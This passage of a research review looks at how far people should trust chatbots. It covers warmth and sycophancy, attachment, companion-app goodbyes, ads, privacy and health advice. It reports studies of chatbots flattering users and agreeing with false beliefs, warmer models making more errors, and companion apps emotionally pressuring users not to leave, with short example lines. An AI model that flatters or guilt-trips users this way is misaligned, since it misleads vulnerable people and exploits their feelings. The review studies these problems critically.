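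None of these researchers trained a model on ratings and observed it become more flattering, so their work supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Cheng and colleagues also argue that companies have little reason to fix the problem, because flattery brings users back. That seems too strong, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Embarrassment can outweigh a company's wish to please users, at least when the flattery is obvious.

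### Warmer models make more mistakes

People often soften the truth to spare each other's feelings, and language models learn from what people write. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suspected that a model trained to sound kind would also learn to avoid unwelcome facts. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), they took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

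The warm models made more mistakes on all four tasks. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the smallest increase on general knowledge (4.9) and the largest on medicine (8.6). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages. The original models were wrong in only 4% to 35% of cases, depending on the task, so the warm ones made about 60% more errors.

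The gap grew when users seemed vulnerable. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when a message mentioned that the writer was sad, and 11 points higher when the user had stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a sad user says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects her, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees.

Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and one did better. Warm replies were shorter, but that explained only a little of the difference. The warm models mostly did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warmth therefore seems to have changed what the models told people more than the information they had learned. A company could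 run the usual tests on a warm model and notice nothing wrong.

This is good causal evidence about models, but it involved no users, so it cannot show whether warmth makes people more trusting. The researchers also trained for warmth alone. A company can train for warmth and accuracy together, and nobody outside the companies knows how much accuracy today's friendlier products have lost, if any. Still, a user with emotional trust in a chatbot feels safe with it because it is kind, and in these five models the kinder versions gave worse answers, particularly to someone who was sad.

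### Does attachment make people more trusting?

Warmth and flattery may make people fond of a chatbot, and that fondness may make them more likely to believe it. To test this, a researcher would have to assign people at random to become attached to a chatbot or not, then compare how much bad advice each group accepts. The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and Google DeepMind each do part of this.

Kirk and colleagues came closest to controlling attachment. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes a model more relationship-seeking when software adds it to those lists. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and shows interest in the user. By multiplying the vector by a number from −1 to +1 before adding it, the researchers could make the same model colder or friendlier.

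In one experiment, 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned to one of five chatbot settings and asked to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the friendly versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and the feeling of being understood by 10.3. They raised reliance by only 2.7 points, which was barely statistically significant, and perceived helpfulness by only 0.2.

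The friendly chatbot made people more attached to it but did not make them think it more useful. Even the small rise in reliance is hard to interpret, because the questions covered both acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to talk to it between sessions, and an attached person would want to talk to it whether or not they believed what it said. The friendly versions had a larger effect on how people saw the chatbot. Participants rated it 14 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, although on average they still placed it nearer to a tool. Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend could well affect alignment trust, which the researchers did not measure.

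Attachment peaked at a moderate friendliness setting, λ = 0.5, and was lower at the friendliest setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.3 on this scale.

The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal and emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed British politics, though they rated the conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Part of the gap in reliance comes from the choice of topics, because hardly anyone can act on a chatbot's views about government policy. The gap is therefore not good evidence that emotional talk makes people depend on advice they don't value.

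A smaller experiment in Singapore had a similar result. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had 52 people chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five evenings and keep a journal for another five. Participants rated AI as considerably more empathetic after the chats than after the journaling, but they didn't trust it more. The trust questions were about competence, such as whether AI can be counted on to be correct. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

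Ibrahim and colleagues studied where people turn for advice, which is closer to alignment trust. They ran five studies of flattery with 3,075 participants in total. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. Including a neutral chatbot avoids the doubt about the *Science* experiments, which compared flattery only with criticism.

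At the end, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattered group than in the neutral one. The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the flattered group would lean further towards AI than one from the neutral group about 55% of the time. Flattered participants also said more often that they intended to act on the chatbot's advice.

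To find out why, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups disappears after adjusting for a third measure. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the turn towards AI, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good for 34%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the three overlap.) Feeling more certain did not account for the turn, and over the three weeks flattered users were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral chatbot.

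This is the best evidence so far that an emotional route to trust exists, but the link between feeling understood and wanting to return is only a correlation. Participants were randomly assigned to the flattering chatbot, so flattery did cause them to feel understood and to lean towards AI. Feeling understood was not itself randomly assigned, so someone who already liked the idea of confiding in a machine might report both feeling understood and wanting to return, without either causing the other. Feeling understood is also not the same as attachment, since a person can feel understood by a stranger without becoming attached to them.

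The flattered group also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with them. A chatbot might therefore seem a better adviser partly because friends seem worse by comparison. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them.

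None of this shows whether people accept more bad advice. Google DeepMind tried to measure that in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For a third of them the chatbot drew on earlier conversations, for another third it drew on a long questionnaire they had filled in, and for the rest it used neither.

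After the last conversation, participants had to think of new uses for a household object with suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. The researchers led them to believe that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers, so they had a reason to reject impossible suggestions. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average. Akbulut and colleagues treat this as a sign of greater susceptibility, but a well-calibrated user would also accept more plausible suggestions without accepting more impossible ones. The finding was also exploratory and could easily be due to chance.

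The trial cannot show whether closeness causes over-reliance, because personalisation did not make people feel any closer to the chatbot. As the days passed, everyone felt closer to it, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. These small changes are what one would expect if attachment increases trust, but also if people simply got used to the chatbot or found its advice good. The researchers could not separate these explanations because the trial had no group without a chatbot and no over-reliance task on the first day.

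The trials suggest that if her companion app were warmer, the woman who loves it would miss it more and might be somewhat more inclined to confide in it. They give little reason to expect that she would stop checking what it tells her.

### Could trust produce attachment instead?

Most theories of trust hold that people usually trust someone before they grow close to them. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues that chatbots may reverse this order. A chatbot starts a friendly exchange at once, so a user may bond with it before she can find out whether it is reliable. The bond may then make her more willing to rely on its recommendations.

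The results from Kirk and colleagues fit part of this. Over the four weeks, people became sadder at the end of conversations, while their ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness under the friendly settings stayed about level and their sense of being understood declined. Growing trust in the chatbot's competence therefore cannot have driven their growing attachment. However, much of the increase in attachment came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly have been a reaction to saying goodbye.

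*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the four-week study that linked longer ChatGPT use with emotional dependence, also found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it. People with a stronger general tendency to become attached tended to be lonelier at the end of the study.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but could not assign them to trust ChatGPT. Trust may have led to dependence, since someone who believes a chatbot's advice has more reason to feel they need it. Dependence may equally have led to trust, because needing something you doubt is uncomfortable. Or an earlier good experience with ChatGPT may have produced both. Most people were not very dependent. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from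 1 to 5.

Conversations between people and their companion chatbots show at least that trust and emotional dependence can occur separately. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, read 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and labelled each user message for 14 kinds of behaviour that may signal too much reliance. They used the label "parasocial trust" when a user treated the chatbot's personal advice as credible, and "emotional dependence" when a user turned to the chatbot itself for comfort. This is a looser use of "dependence" than finding it hard to cope without the chatbot. Another label, "emotional deference", covered users who let the chatbot decide something important about their feelings, such as whether they were overthinking a worry about a relationship.

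Trust appeared in 22 histories, dependence in 16 and deference in 13. At least six histories therefore showed trust without dependence. The published totals are not enough to work out how many people were dependent without trusting. Nguyen and colleagues recorded harm separately. They found it in 10.5% of the histories, and found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2%. Most people who showed these behaviours gave no sign of harm in what they wrote, though a user who acted on bad advice might never have mentioned it to the chatbot.

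Research does not show that the people most likely to become attached to a chatbot are also the most likely to trust it too much. *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, a review of generative AI's potential in psychotherapy, reports that lonelier people are less inclined to trust AI, and that findings on attachment style and trust are mixed. A company that looked for over-trusting users only among its loneliest customers would probably miss some of them.

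## Trusting a chatbot as a friend

A woman who loves her companion app but looks up anything important elsewhere may still trust the app as a friend, because people seldom choose friends for their accuracy. They trust friends to want what is good for them, keep their secrets, tell them unwelcome truths and stay in their lives.

### Wanting what is good for the user

A lonely woman's friend is pleased when she meets other people, even if he then sees less of her, but a company that sells her an AI companion may lose her as a customer. The company's interests and hers overlap a good deal, since a user who gets nothing from an app will stop paying for it. They conflict when she wants something now that she would rather not want. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. A companion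 that keeps a tired user chatting at one in the morning does something similar.

Companies call the time and attention people give a product "engagement". According to Knox and colleagues, the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. How tempting this is depends on how a company earns its money. A company that shows ads earns more from a longer conversation, whereas one that charges a monthly fee earns the same however long the user talks, though it still needs the user to renew.

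The conflict is clearest when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a farewell. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each one emotionally pressured the user to stay.

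Five of the apps produced such replies: PolyBuzz in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. These five averaged 37.4%, far more than the researchers had expected, De Freitas said in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for wellbeing, produced none.

The audit does not show that companies planned this. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer millions of characters, and a possessive character may try to keep the user from leaving because someone wrote it that way. Advertising does not explain the pattern, since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. But the companies profit from the extra time whether or not they planned it, and Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave freely.

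De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five kinds of pressure from the audit, and people could stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

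| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 70 |

All five kept people longer, but even the most effective added less than a minute and a half. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times as much engagement seems to refer to the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold. Curiosity kept people in the chat and anger made them write more, while enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

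Hints that the chatbot had more to say kept people talking longest and did not make them more likely to quit. A company that removed only the messages users complained about would therefore keep the most effective kind. But these hints made up only 15.5% of the pressuring replies in the audit. Companies that had carefully tuned their chatbots' goodbyes to keep people talking would probably have used more of them, which is some evidence that much of the behaviour is a by-product.

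In his later paper, De Freitas argues that a companion that acts hurt also appeals to the user's urge to look after it. A user who leaves must give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to need her. Guilt did not explain the results of the Jessie experiment, but participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier and had little reason to feel guilty about leaving it. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on people who are attached to their companion.

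### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anthropic has publicly committed to keeping Claude free of ads.

OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it labels ads, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence those answers. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not users' conversations. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. Users who decline personalised ads still get ads that match the current topic, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

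Under these rules, ads should not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. In October OpenAI added that its safeguards help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). To apply such a rule, software has to assess how vulnerable a conversation is and set a cutoff. A conversation in which a woman asks how to tell her husband she is leaving may fall on either side of it.

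If OpenAI keeps to its rules, advertisers' payments don't affect which fertiliser its chatbot recommends to a gardener, though she cannot check this herself. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures would be the same whether users had examined the rules and found them sound or had never read them, so they don't show that the trust is justified.

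### Keeping secrets

Unlike a friend, a chatbot does not decide whether to keep a secret. The user's messages go to a company that must be able to see them for its model to answer. The Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* contrasts chatbots with the messaging app Signal, which encrypts messages so that even Signal cannot read them.

OpenAI keeps conversations from personal accounts until the user deletes them, and then usually removes them from its servers within 30 days. It also deletes "temporary" chats within 30 days. It may keep deleted material for longer if it has banned the account or the law requires it. Anyone using a work account should assume that their employer can read their conversations.

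Some strangers can also read users' conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes some to human reviewers, who contact the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, describe a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty to charges of stalking and making threats. A good friend would also have gone to the police, so reporting such threats does not alone make a chatbot a worse confidant. But two users allege in a proposed class action that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

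Conversations also become public by accident. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Google searches were turning up conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's website had published them automatically, apparently without users' knowledge.

Courts can obtain people's conversations with chatbots. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, not counting evidence that lawyers obtained but never used. In criminal cases, the logs often come from the suspect's own phone, because most people agree to a search when police ask. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. In civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other. After a teenager sued Meta and other companies over social media addiction, the companies' lawyers put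 his questions to ChatGPT about his father into the public record.

A court can order a chatbot company to hand over conversations from people who have no part in the lawsuit. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs in a copyright case 20 million randomly chosen conversations, with names removed.

A client can usually refuse to reveal what she told her lawyer, and the law often protects talks with doctors and therapists in a similar way. This protection, called privilege, exists so that people will speak freely to professionals, who have legal duties to keep what they hear confidential. A chatbot has no such duties and no licence that could be revoked.

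In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. Heppner, an executive, had asked it about defence strategies after learning that he was under investigation for fraud. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. A Texas court reached the opposite result about a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in the Israeli business newspaper *Globes*. The law is therefore unsettled for people preparing a legal case, but neither ruling gives someone who has confided in a companion app about an affair much reason to expect protection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers.

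In the latest ruling, in early December 2026, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep secret the ChatGPT conversations of the person who carried out February's school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account before the attack but had not told the police, and Altman later apologised for not doing so.

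Conversations with a human friend are not privileged either, so a court can order the friend to testify about them. But a friend forgets things and may remember them kindly, whereas a chatbot log contains every word, often with timestamps.

For most users the risk is small. OpenAI disclosed data from just over 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier but a tiny share of its users. The woman who told her companion app about an affair will probably never see the conversation again. Her secret is fairly safe because nobody has asked for it, though she mistakenly credits the app's loyalty.

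### Telling unwelcome truths

A friend who hears about a quarrel may say that the other person has a point. Chatbots do this less often than people, and users tend to describe a chatbot that flatters them as objective. The problem can be worse in companion apps. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) reports that Character.AI and Replika sometimes responded with warmth and support to prompts about violent thoughts.

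When a user describes a quarrel with a sister, a friend may have met the sister, while a chatbot usually has only the user's account of her. Even an honest chatbot could therefore miss what a friend would notice. Developers can train models to flatter less, and users can ask for criticism and sometimes get it. But that criticism isn't a sign of devotion, because a chatbot risks nothing by giving it, whereas a friend who says something unwelcome risks the friendship.

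### Staying

A companion chatbot is available at three in the morning and never tires of the user. People are right to count on this from night to night, but not over years, because the companion ends when a company updates the model, adds a safety restriction or closes the service. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, a report by Cheong, Chen and colleagues on a workshop with 13 researchers, quotes a participant who said that "there is always a company behind the service". When a companion ends, some users grieve as they would for a person.

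*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of companion chatbot users, reports that no platform has designed a way for users' relationships with their chatbots to end. Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Those who thought a change in their companion was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to repair it.

The opposite problem also occurs, because users have no natural point at which to stop talking to a companion. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that his companion was a program but worried about how it would manage if he could no longer talk to it. He already felt negligent, though he had no plans to leave.

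People can lose human friends too, because friends move away, quarrel and die. But a friend who stays through a bad year has chosen to, and that choice is evidence of loyalty. A companion chatbot's constant availability doesn't show loyalty, because it would be just as available to someone who insulted it every night.

### Whether anyone cares

Chatbots often write "I'm here for you" to people who say they are lonely. Bhat and Long argue that such sentences spread "affective misinformation", meaning that a chatbot can mislead people through feelings even if it gets no facts wrong. In a friend's message, those words mean that somebody cares. The reader may respond as if that were also true of a chatbot's message, although it isn't.

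Bhat and Long examined six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika, with ten prompts each. They noted design features that suggest an attentive person, such as names, memory and a warm tone. Their example of replies that appear gradually, as if someone were typing, is weak because language models do produce text a fragment at a time. They consider the effect staged because they believe the full answer is ready almost at once. The audit involved no users, so it can show which features might mislead people but not how many people are misled.

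Many users say they are not misled. Bhat and Long themselves cite schoolchildren who called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions in which people described why they turn to chatbots for support. These users valued being able to talk anonymously at any hour, without being judged or burdening anyone. People who post on Reddit may not be typical users, but their reasons make sense.

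None of these benefits requires the chatbot to care. The last one even depends on nobody being there. A woman who confides in an app at night so as not to wake her sister is relieved because she isn't keeping anyone awake. Her comfort is real, like a reader's tears over a novel, and she can feel it without believing anything false.

Knox and colleagues define deception as being led to believe a falsehood by someone's wilful misrepresentation. By that definition, a user who knows that the app is a machine and does not care about her is not deceived on either point. Bhat and Long reply, in effect, that knowing something does not stop a person from feeling otherwise. This is true, but such a feeling becomes a false belief only when the user starts to rely on it, for example by assuming that the app would warn her if its maker's interests conflicted with hers.

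People who say they know a chatbot is a program may still believe it can suffer. The Replika user who worried about his companion wrote that it was "a program", but also that "to me she's real", and he feared that it might curl up alone in a corner for ever. He seems to have been mistaken, or at least undecided, about whether it could suffer.

A user may know that a chatbot feels nothing for her and still wrongly assume that no one at the company running it can read what she writes, because the conversation feels private. Warnings that she is talking to a machine would not correct this mistake.

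A company can use a chatbot's simulated care to influence people even when they know they are talking to an AI. The people who talked to Jessie knew that she was an AI companion, but they stayed longer when she pressed them to, and many were careful not to hurt her feelings.

### Which mistakes a better chatbot could fix

Some trust in a chatbot friend is excessive only in degree, because a better product could deserve it. Developers could make a companion more candid, and a company could promise to keep it running or to give users a year's notice before shutting it down. Privacy could improve if companies stored conversations for less time, if fewer people could read them, or if the law gave them the protection that Altman wants. Users can also reasonably trust one company's conduct more than another's, as the difference between Flourish and PolyBuzz shows.

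Trusting a chatbot to be loyal is a mistake about what kind of thing it is. Current chatbots do not want what is good for a user, choose to keep her secret or stay with her out of devotion, and making them warmer or more accurate would not change that. The woman who told her app about the affair can still enjoy its company without believing that it is on her side. If she trusts anything to protect her secret, it should be the company's privacy policy and the law that applies to it.

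## Following a chatbot's advice on health, money, work and relationships

Bad advice from a chatbot does harm when someone acts on it, so the harm depends on how often people follow chatbots' advice as well as how often that advice is wrong. By contrast, a woman can believe for years that her companion app is loyal without being harmed by the mistake.

### Whether people act on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on whether people follow chatbots' personal advice. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 2,302 UK residents to choose health, careers or relationships. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants returned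 and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Among those who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who could also receive advice, such as what to plant in a garden. Discussing a personal problem raised the rate by about 16 percentage points. Most people seem to try what a chatbot suggests in a friendly conversation, though these figures rely on their own reports.

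The result was not limited to GPT-4o. The researchers later enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group, according to *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (Yamashita, 2026), on the Japanese news site ITmedia.

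In the original trial, Luettgau and colleagues also gave the chatbot some participants' questionnaire answers, which raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling the chatbot to give more concrete advice, or to follow professional safety practice, made no reliable difference. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which counts against the idea that they only reported things they would have done anyway.

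People should demand more reliable advice when they have more to lose, but participants showed little sign of doing so. The researchers used software to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of participants followed advice even when the software rated its stakes high or very high, and more than 65% did in the enlarged trial. People with very severe problems followed the advice least often, but 62% of them still did.

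Following the advice gave people no more lasting improvement in well-being than chatting about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, so advice about problems doesn't seem to have made this more likely.

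A questionnaire about mood and well-being would miss some benefits. Someone who finally has a mole checked may be no happier three weeks later.

### Why high compliance need not be misplaced trust

Participants followed the chatbot's advice almost as often when the stakes were higher, which Luettgau and colleagues see as a possible sign of miscalibrated trust. But people who follow good advice three times out of four are not trusting it too much, and the advice in this trial was rarely dangerous. Software checked every reply before the participant saw it and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the rejected replies and judged that potentially harmful ones made up 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

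If advice is right 99% of the time, a person can reasonably act on it even when the possible loss is many times the possible benefit, so people would not need to follow it much less often as the stakes rose. But the researchers checked whether the advice was harmful, not whether it was right. A suggestion to ask for a transfer to another department would pass that check even if it didn't suit the person who got it.

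The 75.6% figure is also self-reported. A participant the chatbot told to exercise more could truthfully say he had followed its advice after one walk. Other participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed a decision as people made it. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some participants first discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without talking to anyone, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

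When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbots' suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90, so their advice should have had about the same effect. The chatbot also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, which left little advice to follow. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people trusted the chatbot and then ignored it. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it moved towards the user's position.

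Weak competition partly explains the high ratings. Human advisers typed about 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot typed 525. More than a third of the people with a human adviser did not believe they were talking to a human.

Results can differ when someone has instructed the model to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers in asking people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and found that the AI was more persuasive. The lottery experiment is therefore weak evidence that chatbots cannot change what people do with their money.

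*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined what makes people accept a chatbot's advice on everyday moral dilemmas. In one study, participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but found AI advice equally persuasive. In another, the chatbot's past performance had no effect on how persuasive it was. In the third, the chatbot defended its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues summarise this last result more firmly, saying that adoption rates were low for badly justified advice.

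Rejecting absurd reasons gives users little protection, because chatbots usually give sensible-sounding reasons for bad recommendations. Landes and colleagues' participants did not even need reasons. The finding about past performance is more worrying, because a track record is the best evidence most users have of how far to trust a chatbot.

### Wrong answers about health

People without medical training can rarely tell a bad medical answer from a good one by reading it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, 300 people rated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives average trustworthiness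 ratings of 4.26 for accurate AI answers, 4.06 for inaccurate AI answers and 3.85 for doctors' answers. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from the AI, so the study provides little evidence about trust in chatbots as such. It shows that readers trusted wrong answers about as much as they trusted a doctor's.

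In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), an Oxford-led team, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of the chatbots GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

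Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than the people using the models at naming conditions, and about as well at choosing what to do.

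| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the models' knowledge went unused because people didn't give them enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people began by giving only part of the relevant information. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

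More correct suggestions were lost when participants chose which ones to believe. The chatbots mentioned about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they picked among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution. Telling them to trust the chatbot less would have made them reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

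The participants were only imagining the symptoms they read about. A man who is really dizzy knows more about his dizziness than someone reading a description of it, though he may also be more frightened. The three models are old, but they already named conditions from a full description 95% of the time, so newer models have little room to improve at that task. To help users, a chatbot has to get a full description from them.

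Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered a chatbot of the same name to users of the Fitbit app, 13,917 of whom described real symptoms to one of five versions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the others asked follow-up questions before listing likely diagnoses. The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate.

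For 517 people whose doctors had given them a diagnosis, SymptomAI's list was also more likely to include it than the lists of clinicians who read the same conversations. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they couldn't question or examine the patients. The study also measured whether the chatbot was right, not what people did next, and many participants in the Oxford trial went wrong at that stage. But it shows that asking questions can improve a chatbot's performance without adding knowledge to its underlying model.

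### Can a chatbot recognise an emergency?

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. A month later a team at the Icahn School of Medicine published its first independent safety test, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The team wrote 60 cases, each in 16 variations, and compared the chatbot's judgement of how urgently the patient needed care with three physicians' judgements. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the study, said in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that the chatbot did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled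 when the danger was less obvious.

The 52% figure represents 33 wrong answers out of 64, all from four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that these were the only unambiguous emergencies among the 60 cases. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The original test also made the chatbot answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions.

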